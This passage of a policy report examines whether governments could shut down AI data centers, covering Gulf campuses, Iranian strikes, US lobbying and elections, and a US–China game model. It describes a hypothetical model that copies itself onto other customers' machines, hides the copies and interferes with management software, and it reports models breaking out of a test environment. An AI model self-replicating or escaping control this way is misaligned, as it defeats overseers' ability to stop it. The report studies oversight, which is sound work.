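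Far more money is supposed to flow from the Gulf to the United States than the other way. The UAE says it has committed $1.4 trillion to its American partnership, which covers more than AI. Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November 2025. In the other direction, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 in 2024, and American companies are partners in Stargate UAE. Both Gulf totals are pledges, and neither government has to follow a fixed spending schedule that outsiders can check.

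### Iranian attacks on data centers

War broke out with Iran in February 2026. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that houses American troops.

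Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first gigawatt would probably go ahead at the original site with more protection, while the UAE would spread the rest around the country, perhaps putting some of it underground or inside mountains. Officials were also considering air defenses and more backup power. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Construction continued in Saudi Arabia too, and Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to a September 2026 report in Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper.

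The attacks show that these economies can survive the sudden loss of some data centers, although nobody there chose it. The redesign would make a deliberate shutdown harder, because officials would have to find and cut off several protected sites, each with its own backup power, instead of one campus.

The war seems to have made the Gulf states more anxious to reassure investors, although Block argued that governments pay less attention to investors during a major war. The Gulf states had marketed themselves as safe places to do business, and the war damaged that reputation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE and the United States as the most attractive of ten countries for an AI data center, but an 18-month delay caused by war would drop the UAE to fourth. The Emirati government already has to persuade companies that their servers are safe from Iran, so it would not want them to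 worry about its own officials as well.

### No published duty to stop a facility

| Agreement or rule | What the host or its company must do | What remains unpublished | Published right or duty to stop a facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UAE partnership, May 2025 | Prevent diversion, check customers, meet US security standards | The full agreement | None |
| US-Saudi partnership, November 2025 | Protect US technology from foreign influence | The memorandum | None |
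| Chip approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Meet security and reporting requirements | The requirements | None |
| US export rule for the UAE, July 2026 | Get a license before chips go to anyone not on the approved list | Nothing; the rule is public | None |

The unpublished documents might contain a power to shut facilities down. It would most likely be in the conditions on the chip approvals, because these could require G42 or Humain to report serious incidents to Washington. According to the UAE Embassy, a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 also sets binding standards for "responsible AI", cybersecurity and export controls, but the embassy's summary does not include a right to shut anything down.

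G42 is also testing a system that would let American officials see in real time how its US-made chips are being used. The system tracks each computing job cryptographically and checks that the user is authorized. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised it but described it as voluntary. The system addresses the fear that a Chinese company might secretly rent the chips, but an authorized American company would still pass the check if it had lost control of its model. The records might then help investigators find where the model had been running.

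The published texts set conditions for receiving and using chips, but no host has publicly promised to keep the chips running. A host that cut the power to a data center would therefore not breach those texts. It might breach private contracts with the operator or its customers, and those contracts could include penalties for lost service.

Taking over the machines would be riskier than switching them off. The July rule covers transfers within the UAE as well as exports to it. Emirati government agencies are approved recipients, but state-owned companies are approved only if the list names them. If officials seized an American company's servers and gave them to an unlisted state company to examine, that company would need a US license.

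### A misbehaving model in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company runs its newest model on 200 megawatts of chips at the campus. Its engineers in California discover that the model has been copying itself onto other customers' machines and hiding the copies.

The company would know first and could act fastest, stopping the model remotely within minutes if its management software still worked. But a new site of that size would earn nearly $400 million a month at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, so the company would be tempted to try a cheaper remedy, such as restricting the model while it investigated. It could not lawfully search or switch off other customers' machines without their cooperation. If the model had interfered with the management software, the company would need people at the site to cut the power.

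The US government could order the company to stop, because an American company must obey American law wherever its servers are. An export-control order in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline. The government could also withdraw approvals for new chips. The July rule took effect without a public comment period, so the Commerce Department could probably tighten it just as quickly. Either step might fail to stop copies already running on other companies' machines. American officials have no authority to cut off electricity in Abu Dhabi, so they would have to ask the UAE to do it. A shutdown would deprive the United States of some of the overseas capacity it wants in its competition with China, and a public dispute could strain relations with a military partner.

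The Emirati government could cut the power to the whole campus, including machines whose owners did not know they were infected. It controls Abu Dhabi's electricity network, and the official responsible for national security also heads the family interest that controls G42. But the government would lack information, because G42's tracking system covers only G42's own clusters, and an American company would probably tell Washington about the problem before it told Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials would alarm every other American tenant if they acted on their own suspicion and were wrong, but they could lose access to the next generation of chips if they waited and the copies spread.

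The Emirati government, Washington and the company would probably act quickly if they agreed on the evidence. The case would be harder if the company insisted that the model was under control and Washington believed the company. Emirati engineers might see unusual network traffic leaving the campus, but they would have no published right to inspect the model and no agreed procedure for getting the Americans to take their warning seriously.

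### Growth plans and dependence on American chips

Both countries see AI as a way to depend less on oil, which makes them reluctant to interrupt it. They are also committing resources that would be hard to use for anything else. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If a government built power plants for the campus and then shut the campus down, it would also lose the income from the plants.

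Lindblom and Block had private investors in mind. The Saudi state owns Humain through its investment fund and its oil company, so it would itself bear much of the loss from a shutdown. It would not punish itself by refusing to invest again, but the American customers and foreign capital it still needs could go elsewhere. For now, a shutdown would cause little loss because most of the planned capacity does not exist. Oil still supplies most of the Saudi government's revenue, and a shutdown in 2026 would barely affect the budget, though that may no longer be true by 2030.

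Centralized rule could make a shutdown much faster in the UAE or Saudi Arabia than in Virginia or Ireland. A few senior officials could order one without needing a council vote or worrying about an election, and an operator would have less chance of blocking them in court. But concentrated power also creates a conflict of interest in the UAE, where Sheikh Tahnoun would be weighing a threat to national security against the interests of a company he controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which would delay the decision if junior staff were afraid to report a problem.

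The hosts depend on American chips, which gives them a strong reason to comply with a request from Washington. Ambassador Al Otaiba has described the UAE as "all in on American tech" and said it is not hedging. G42's approval also expires in April 2027, so a refusal before then could jeopardize its renewal.

The decision rule can include this pressure. Let F be what the host would lose by defying Washington, mainly future chips and military cooperation. If Washington asks for a shutdown, acting spares the host this loss, and the rule becomes

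p × s × H > C + R − F

If Washington wants the site to stay on, acting alone incurs the loss, and the right-hand side becomes C + R + F.

This example again assumes a $10 trillion catastrophe, half of it preventable, with no loss to rivals. It also assumes that the UAE counts only $13 billion of the harm, roughly in proportion to its share of the world's population, and that F is $5 billion. The table overstates C because it treats all of the site's lost revenue as a cost to the UAE, when much of that money belongs to the operator. These figures are also illustrative.

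| Length of shutdown | Cost to the UAE | Threshold if Washington is neutral | If Washington asks for it | If Washington objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.4 billion | 6% | 0% | 83% |
| One year | $4.8 billion | 74% | 0% | Above 100% |

The American government's judgment would matter more than the UAE's own in deciding whether to close a site. The UAE would close it at Washington's request even if its own officials saw no danger. It would close the site for a month over Washington's objection only if it were nearly certain of a catastrophe, and it would never do so for a year.

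American pressure has limits, however. Washington might hesitate to threaten countries that have pledged about $2.4 trillion in investment and that host its forces during a war. Withholding new chips from a host that refused a request would also work slowly, since the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. They would take several years to become outdated, while a dangerous model could spread within hours.

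## Company money and voter opposition in the 2026 US elections

AI companies have good reason to seek influence over American officials, who can act against data centers at home and, as the Abu Dhabi example illustrates, pressure host governments abroad. In 2026 the companies and their investors spent heavily on lobbying and congressional elections. But on November 3 voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and several industry-backed candidates lost close races.

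### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.1 million. Specialist AI developers spend less but are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The figures below come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, except for Amazon's, which is from Quartz (2026).

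| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million |
| Microsoft | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending continued to grow in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Companies lobby on many subjects, and some want more oversight of AI, so these sums do not measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

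### Two networks with different aims

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the network had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

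Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. This condition has limited effect if the gift frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, with tens of millions of dollars, to support state candidates who favor light regulation.

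AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to affiliated political groups before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The two networks of AI super PACs spent much less, a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan.

### How the races ended

More than a quarter of that $79 million went into the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not gain Leading the Future a vote for light regulation.

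In the general election, its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the Ohio race also attracted $64 million in hostile spending, but from the cryptocurrency industry.

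The networks can point to better results in the primaries. When an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website was published, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, and two had yet to face voters. But a committee can raise its success rate by supporting people who would win anyway. White shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied, won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

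By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Campaign finance specialists told him that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The losses do not prove that AI money repelled voters, because Democrats won control of Congress and Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their advertisements. However, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping the Democrats. At the least, candidates whom opponents had tied to an unpopular industry lost despite the money.

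### Forty-one ballot measures

The 41 local measures were in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five, including Piqua and Urbana, that banned all data centers. Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory. A Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception to this opposition was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra layer of review for industrial projects.

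Measures usually reach the ballot only where people have organized against a project, so these communities were not a random sample. But polls also found wide opposition. A Gallup survey in 2026 found that about 71% of American adults opposed a data center in their area and barely a quarter were in favor, according to The McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in June only 27% of voters told the pollster Echelon Insights they would support one in their community, less than for any other project in the poll, including a nuclear power plant. In September 2025, a poll cited by Fortune (2025) had found that 44% would welcome one nearby. The questions differed, so support may have fallen less than these figures suggest.

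Between April and June 2025, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 data center proposals worth $98 billion, two-thirds of those that the research group Data Center Watch was tracking, according to Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a data center ban that stopped at least one project that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* reports that someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

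State politicians have responded more cautiously than voters. By April 2026, legislators in at least six states, including New York, Georgia and Virginia, had introduced bills to temporarily halt data center construction. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In 2025, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted of a $20 billion Amazon plan. During the 2026 campaign, while a Republican opponent was promising to halt data centers, he signed an order imposing strict new requirements on developers.

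### Bills, water and noise

Electricity prices are the most immediate complaint. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion of price increases in one year to data center demand. Tran calculates that this comes to $300 to $400 per household a year if customers bear all of it. Some analysts partly blame PJM's market design and poor forecasting.

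People in dry regions worry about water use, and neighbors of existing sites complain about noise from cooling equipment and generators. Secrecy makes these disputes worse. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data center for over a year before residents found out.

Fear of AI itself plays a smaller part in voter opposition. Gallup's respondents mainly cited the environment and their quality of life, according to the Campaign Legal Center. But in a 2026 Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Young adults worried most about jobs. Losing control of AI would be a different kind of danger, and a campaign against high electricity bills would not prepare voters to judge it.

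### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez connected the local complaints to the dangers of AI in a bill they introduced in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release, checking among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, and affected communities could reject them.

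The bill has not become law, and it would not close any existing site. But its ban on upgrades goes further than the moratoria in Loudoun or Amsterdam. On a strict reading, owners could not replace their servers with better ones, so a site that trained frontier models in 2026 would fall further behind every year. Loudoun's revenue from taxing computers would shrink as the machines aged. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which would probably cut off the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

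These effects would slow AI's growth over several years but would do little in an emergency, when a government might have only hours to stop a model already running.

### How money could affect a shutdown decision

Lobbying gives companies access to the people who would decide whether to shut down a facility. In 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. If the government were considering a shutdown, a company with these contacts could present its case within hours, while independent researchers or the data center's neighbors might not know that a decision was pending.

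Companies also have knowledge that officials lack. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta paid for 86. More importantly, officials would depend on the developer to tell them whether a misbehaving model was contained, as in the Abu Dhabi example. A company that sincerely believed its safeguards worked could, without threatening anyone, persuade officials that p, the probability of catastrophe, was below their threshold.

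Hostile advertising affects the political part of C, the domestic cost. White argues that the cryptocurrency super PACs drew much of their power in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses in November have weakened it. The AI networks have probably also lost some of their power to intimidate, but they could still spend far more than they did in 2026. The Carnegie researchers estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month, so the owner of one such site would lose more in a month's shutdown than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Companies might also influence the public less openly. Barnett cites a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

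Promises of investment matter most to local and state governments. Before the election, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers. A mayor whose fire department relied on this money would have another reason to leave the data center running, though mayors would rarely make that decision alone.

Money from supporters of stronger AI safeguards may not help much either. Anthropic and Public First want stronger safeguards in general, but Anthropic would have the same commercial reasons as any other company to resist shutting down a data center that ran its models. Its competitors might lobby for the shutdown.

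### What political scientists have found

Research on whether contributions change legislators' votes is inconclusive. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction. A legislator's party, own beliefs and district explained votes much better. *Some Talk* (Stratmann, 2005) statistically combined similar studies and concluded that contributions do have some effect. Cause and effect are hard to separate because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Both reviews predate the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that led to super PACs.

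The evidence that donations help people get access to officials is stronger. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an activist group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group randomly chose whether to describe the attendees as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors.

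Access to officials probably matters more in a shutdown decision than in an ordinary vote. A vote on a bill is public and follows months of argument, so party and constituents constrain how legislators vote. A few officials could decide on a shutdown privately in a day, using whatever information reached them first.

Technology companies have also gained influence in places where they cannot spend freely on elections. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying European Union institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta's share was about €10 million, less than half of what it spent in Washington. Irish law bars political parties from accepting more than €2,500 a year from any one donor, but Irish ministers defended Apple's tax arrangements and resisted a moratorium on data centers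 because they feared losing investment. This suggests that tighter American campaign finance laws would leave much of the industry's influence in place.

### From blocking new sites to disconnecting one

Hostility to data centers could make a shutdown easier. If a governor had closed one in 2026, the public would have sympathized less with the owner than in 2024, and nearby residents might have welcomed the end of the noise. A politician who had campaigned against data centers would also have less to lose by angering the industry. These attitudes lower the political part of C, even if they stem from voters' electricity bills.

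Voters who block a new data center give up little that they already have. Residents of Piqua can ban data centers from the town and still use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. None of the measures that Trapnell describes would close an operating site. No national pollster appears to have asked whether people would disconnect one because its AI had become dangerous, and many might refuse if their employer, hospital or bank depended on it.

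A data center's users also outnumber its neighbors. Suppose, for illustration, that 70,000 local residents want a site closed and 5 million people around the country use the AI it runs. If one user in ten objected to the shutdown, the objectors would outnumber those residents by about seven to one. A county board might side with the residents, but Congress and the president would hear mostly from users.

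Users would complain less if the company could quickly move its work to other data centers, but then a dangerous model could probably move too. The shutdowns that stopped the most AI would therefore often interrupt services for the most people, except at sites used only for training. So hostility to data centers is most likely to help a government that acts before a model goes into general use.

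## Competition with China as a reason to keep AI running

Voters in the 2026 ballot measures were deciding what to allow in their own towns. Federal officials, unlike county boards, have to consider that if the United States shut down AI while China kept developing it, China might overtake the United States. In the decision rule, this loss to rivals is R. The Trump administration has built much of its AI policy around avoiding it.

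### Federal documents from 2025 and 2026

In the opening statement of the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a "national security imperative" to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

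The administration used the same argument against state AI laws. The plan recommended steering AI-related federal money away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with the stated aim of enhancing America's "global AI dominance". The department has also filed a brief supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a dispute over gas turbines near Memphis. In July 2025, however, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

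The December order directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave most state laws on data center infrastructure in place. Some states have since restricted data centers. According to Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections in August 2026 until the state finished an audit, and New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest sites. Depp opposes such freezes and argues that a blocked data center goes elsewhere. If so, one state's refusal does little to weaken the United States against China, because a project that moves from Texas to Pennsylvania still adds to American capacity. The China argument is stronger against a nationwide federal shutdown than against a state freeze.

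On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which states that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

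Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The clause does not stop the government from using other laws against a particular model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to issue the directive that took two Anthropic models offline. The administration was committed to winning the race, but it still disrupted a leading American company.

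### Chinese official positions

The Chinese government has also tied AI to national strength. In a 2017 development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a "new focus of international competition" and set the goal of making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030.

Chinese diplomats emphasize cooperation on AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, the deputy foreign minister welcomed a new UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel as a "significant step forward", according to *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, then called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, according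 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China gives up little by making such statements, and they do not show what it would do if one of its own systems became dangerous.

### The race as a game

A simple two-player game shows when competition would make both countries continue developing and running advanced AI. Each government chooses whether to continue or stop. If either continues, both countries face a danger, d. The payoffs are illustrative.

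| | China continues | China stops |
|---|---|---|
| **United States continues** | Each gets 2 − d | United States gets 3 − d; China gets −1 − d |
| **United States stops** | United States gets −1 − d; China gets 3 − d | Each gets 1 |

If China continues, the United States does better by continuing too, whatever the value of d. It gets 2 − d instead of −1 − d, because stopping alone gives up the benefits of AI without removing the danger. If China stops, the United States gets 3 − d by continuing and 1 by stopping, so it should continue as long as d is below 2. China faces the same choices.

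When d is below 1, both countries do better by racing than by stopping together, which would give each 1. When d is between 1 and 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best choice leaves both worse off. At d = 1.5, for example, each gets 0.5 if both race and 1 if both stop. But if one stopped, the other could get 1.5 by continuing, so neither can rely on a promise to stop. When d is above 2, a country gets less by continuing alone than by joining the other in stopping. At d = 3, for example, it would get 0 instead of 1. Each country will then stop if it is sure the other will, but continue if it is sure the other won't.

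In practice neither country would be sure. Suppose that one of them thinks its rival will stop with probability q. Compared with continuing, stopping gains it d − 2 if the rival also stops and loses it 3 if the rival doesn't. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

q × (d − 2) > 3 × (1 − q), which simplifies to q > 3 / (d + 1)

At d = 3, a country would need to be more than 75% confident that its rival would stop. The threshold would fall to 50% at d = 5 and 30% at d = 9. A country could therefore stop with less trust in its rival if the evidence of danger were stronger, or on weaker evidence if it had better ways of checking on the rival.

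A joint stop also requires the two governments to roughly agree about the danger. If American officials put d at 5 and Chinese officials put it at 1.5, China would continue regardless of what it expected the United States to do. American officials who understood this would continue as well, even though they thought the race was very dangerous. To get a joint stop, they would first have to convince China of the danger.

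### How exercise participants judged a Chinese program

RAND, an American research institute, tested how people reason about such choices in an exercise called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs, in which participants had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is AI that is roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. A leading American company then asked for government support because it believed it had already reached AGI.

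Participants disagreed partly because they weighed threats to humanity differently against the risk of falling behind China. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about the benefits of finishing first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

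Participants had to make these judgments without knowing whether the Chinese timetable or the American company's claim was realistic. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation in the meantime. The scenario started with a rival's progress, so nobody had to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving American system. But officials who thought like the more competitive participants would probably see even a short shutdown as helping China.

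### Shutting down one system

In the game, a country either stops completely or not at all, but a government could close a single dangerous system without ending its national AI program. Suppose the United States would lose 0.1 on the game's scale by closing the system, compared with 3 if it alone gave up the race, and that the closure would remove half the danger. Closing the system would then be worthwhile whenever d was above 0.2, whatever China did. A government could therefore believe that the race was worth running (d below 1) and still have good reason to shut the system down.

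The United States would probably keep its lead over China if it shut down some sites. The Carnegie researchers put its share of the world's high-performance AI compute at about 75%. If it closed sites with 2% of its own capacity (an illustrative figure), that share would fall only to 74.6%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a shutdown of a few weeks would reduce that lead only slightly, although a lead in chips does not guarantee an equally long lead in models.

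But a shutdown could do much more harm if the fault extended beyond one system. The same model might be running in dozens of data centers and helping the military, or several companies might have used the training method that made it dangerous. To be safe, a government would then have to switch off much of the country's best AI, which would be closer to the unilateral stop in the game.

### Shared danger and calls to slow down together

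China would also suffer if an American AI escaped everyone's control, so it might prefer a shutdown to a chance of getting ahead. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. In a speech on November 10, 2026, Bessent said that talks between the two countries were meant to guard against shared risks, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he believes what he says, he may put d below 2, and in the game he would then continue even if he was certain that China would stop.

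Many people who build AI want to slow it down jointly. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies accept embedded outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints for new capabilities. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

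These calls weaken the claim that only people outside the industry want restraint. Executives might also welcome coordination for commercial reasons, because a company that slows down along with its competitors would lose fewer customers than if it slowed down alone. But the four companies whose leaders backed the September proposal are all American or American-owned. An agreement among them would reduce competition within the United States without binding any Chinese developer, and American officials could object that it let China catch up. Perez adds that pacing would not settle who may stop a system already running, or what evidence they would need.

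### Verification and bad faith

Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Inspectors could find the large data centers that hold most AI computing power, but a government that expected a ban could stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Either side might also find a way to defeat the monitoring equipment on its chips. Deletion is even harder to verify, because a country that had erased every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it.

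Disconnecting a data center is easier to check. If states took the last resort that Barnett describes and powered off their chips, inspectors from rival countries could confirm it by checking whether the machines had power, without understanding what any model was doing. They could still miss undeclared sites. If inspections left each government 60% confident that the other had stopped, the game's rule would justify stopping at d = 5 but not at d = 3.

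Each side also has reasons to doubt the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American officials warned that a Chinese system was out of control, Beijing might see this as an attempt to slow China down. If the system had already attacked American networks, Washington might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

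Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Some Americans hope for more, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who has proposed agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that his proposal treats an early dialogue like an arms control negotiation.

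### The talks in late 2026

The first official AI dialogue between the two governments, in May 2024, produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

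Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By November 17, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which could help them reach similar estimates of d. An alert alone might not do this.

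Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That agreement concerns military use of AI, so a country could keep it while leaving a dangerous commercial system running.

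Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the restrictions could test the improvement in relations. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government appears to have publicly promised to shut down a dangerous system at the other's request, or to let the other's inspectors verify the shutdown.

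## xAI's gas turbines near Memphis

In June 2026, the US Justice Department cited the military value of AI in opposing a lawsuit that could cut power to Colossus 2, a running data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The data center belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and draws electricity from dozens of gas turbines that have no air pollution permits. Local, state and federal regulators all had chances to stop the turbines, but none appears to have ordered xAI to switch one off.

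### Turbines first, permits later

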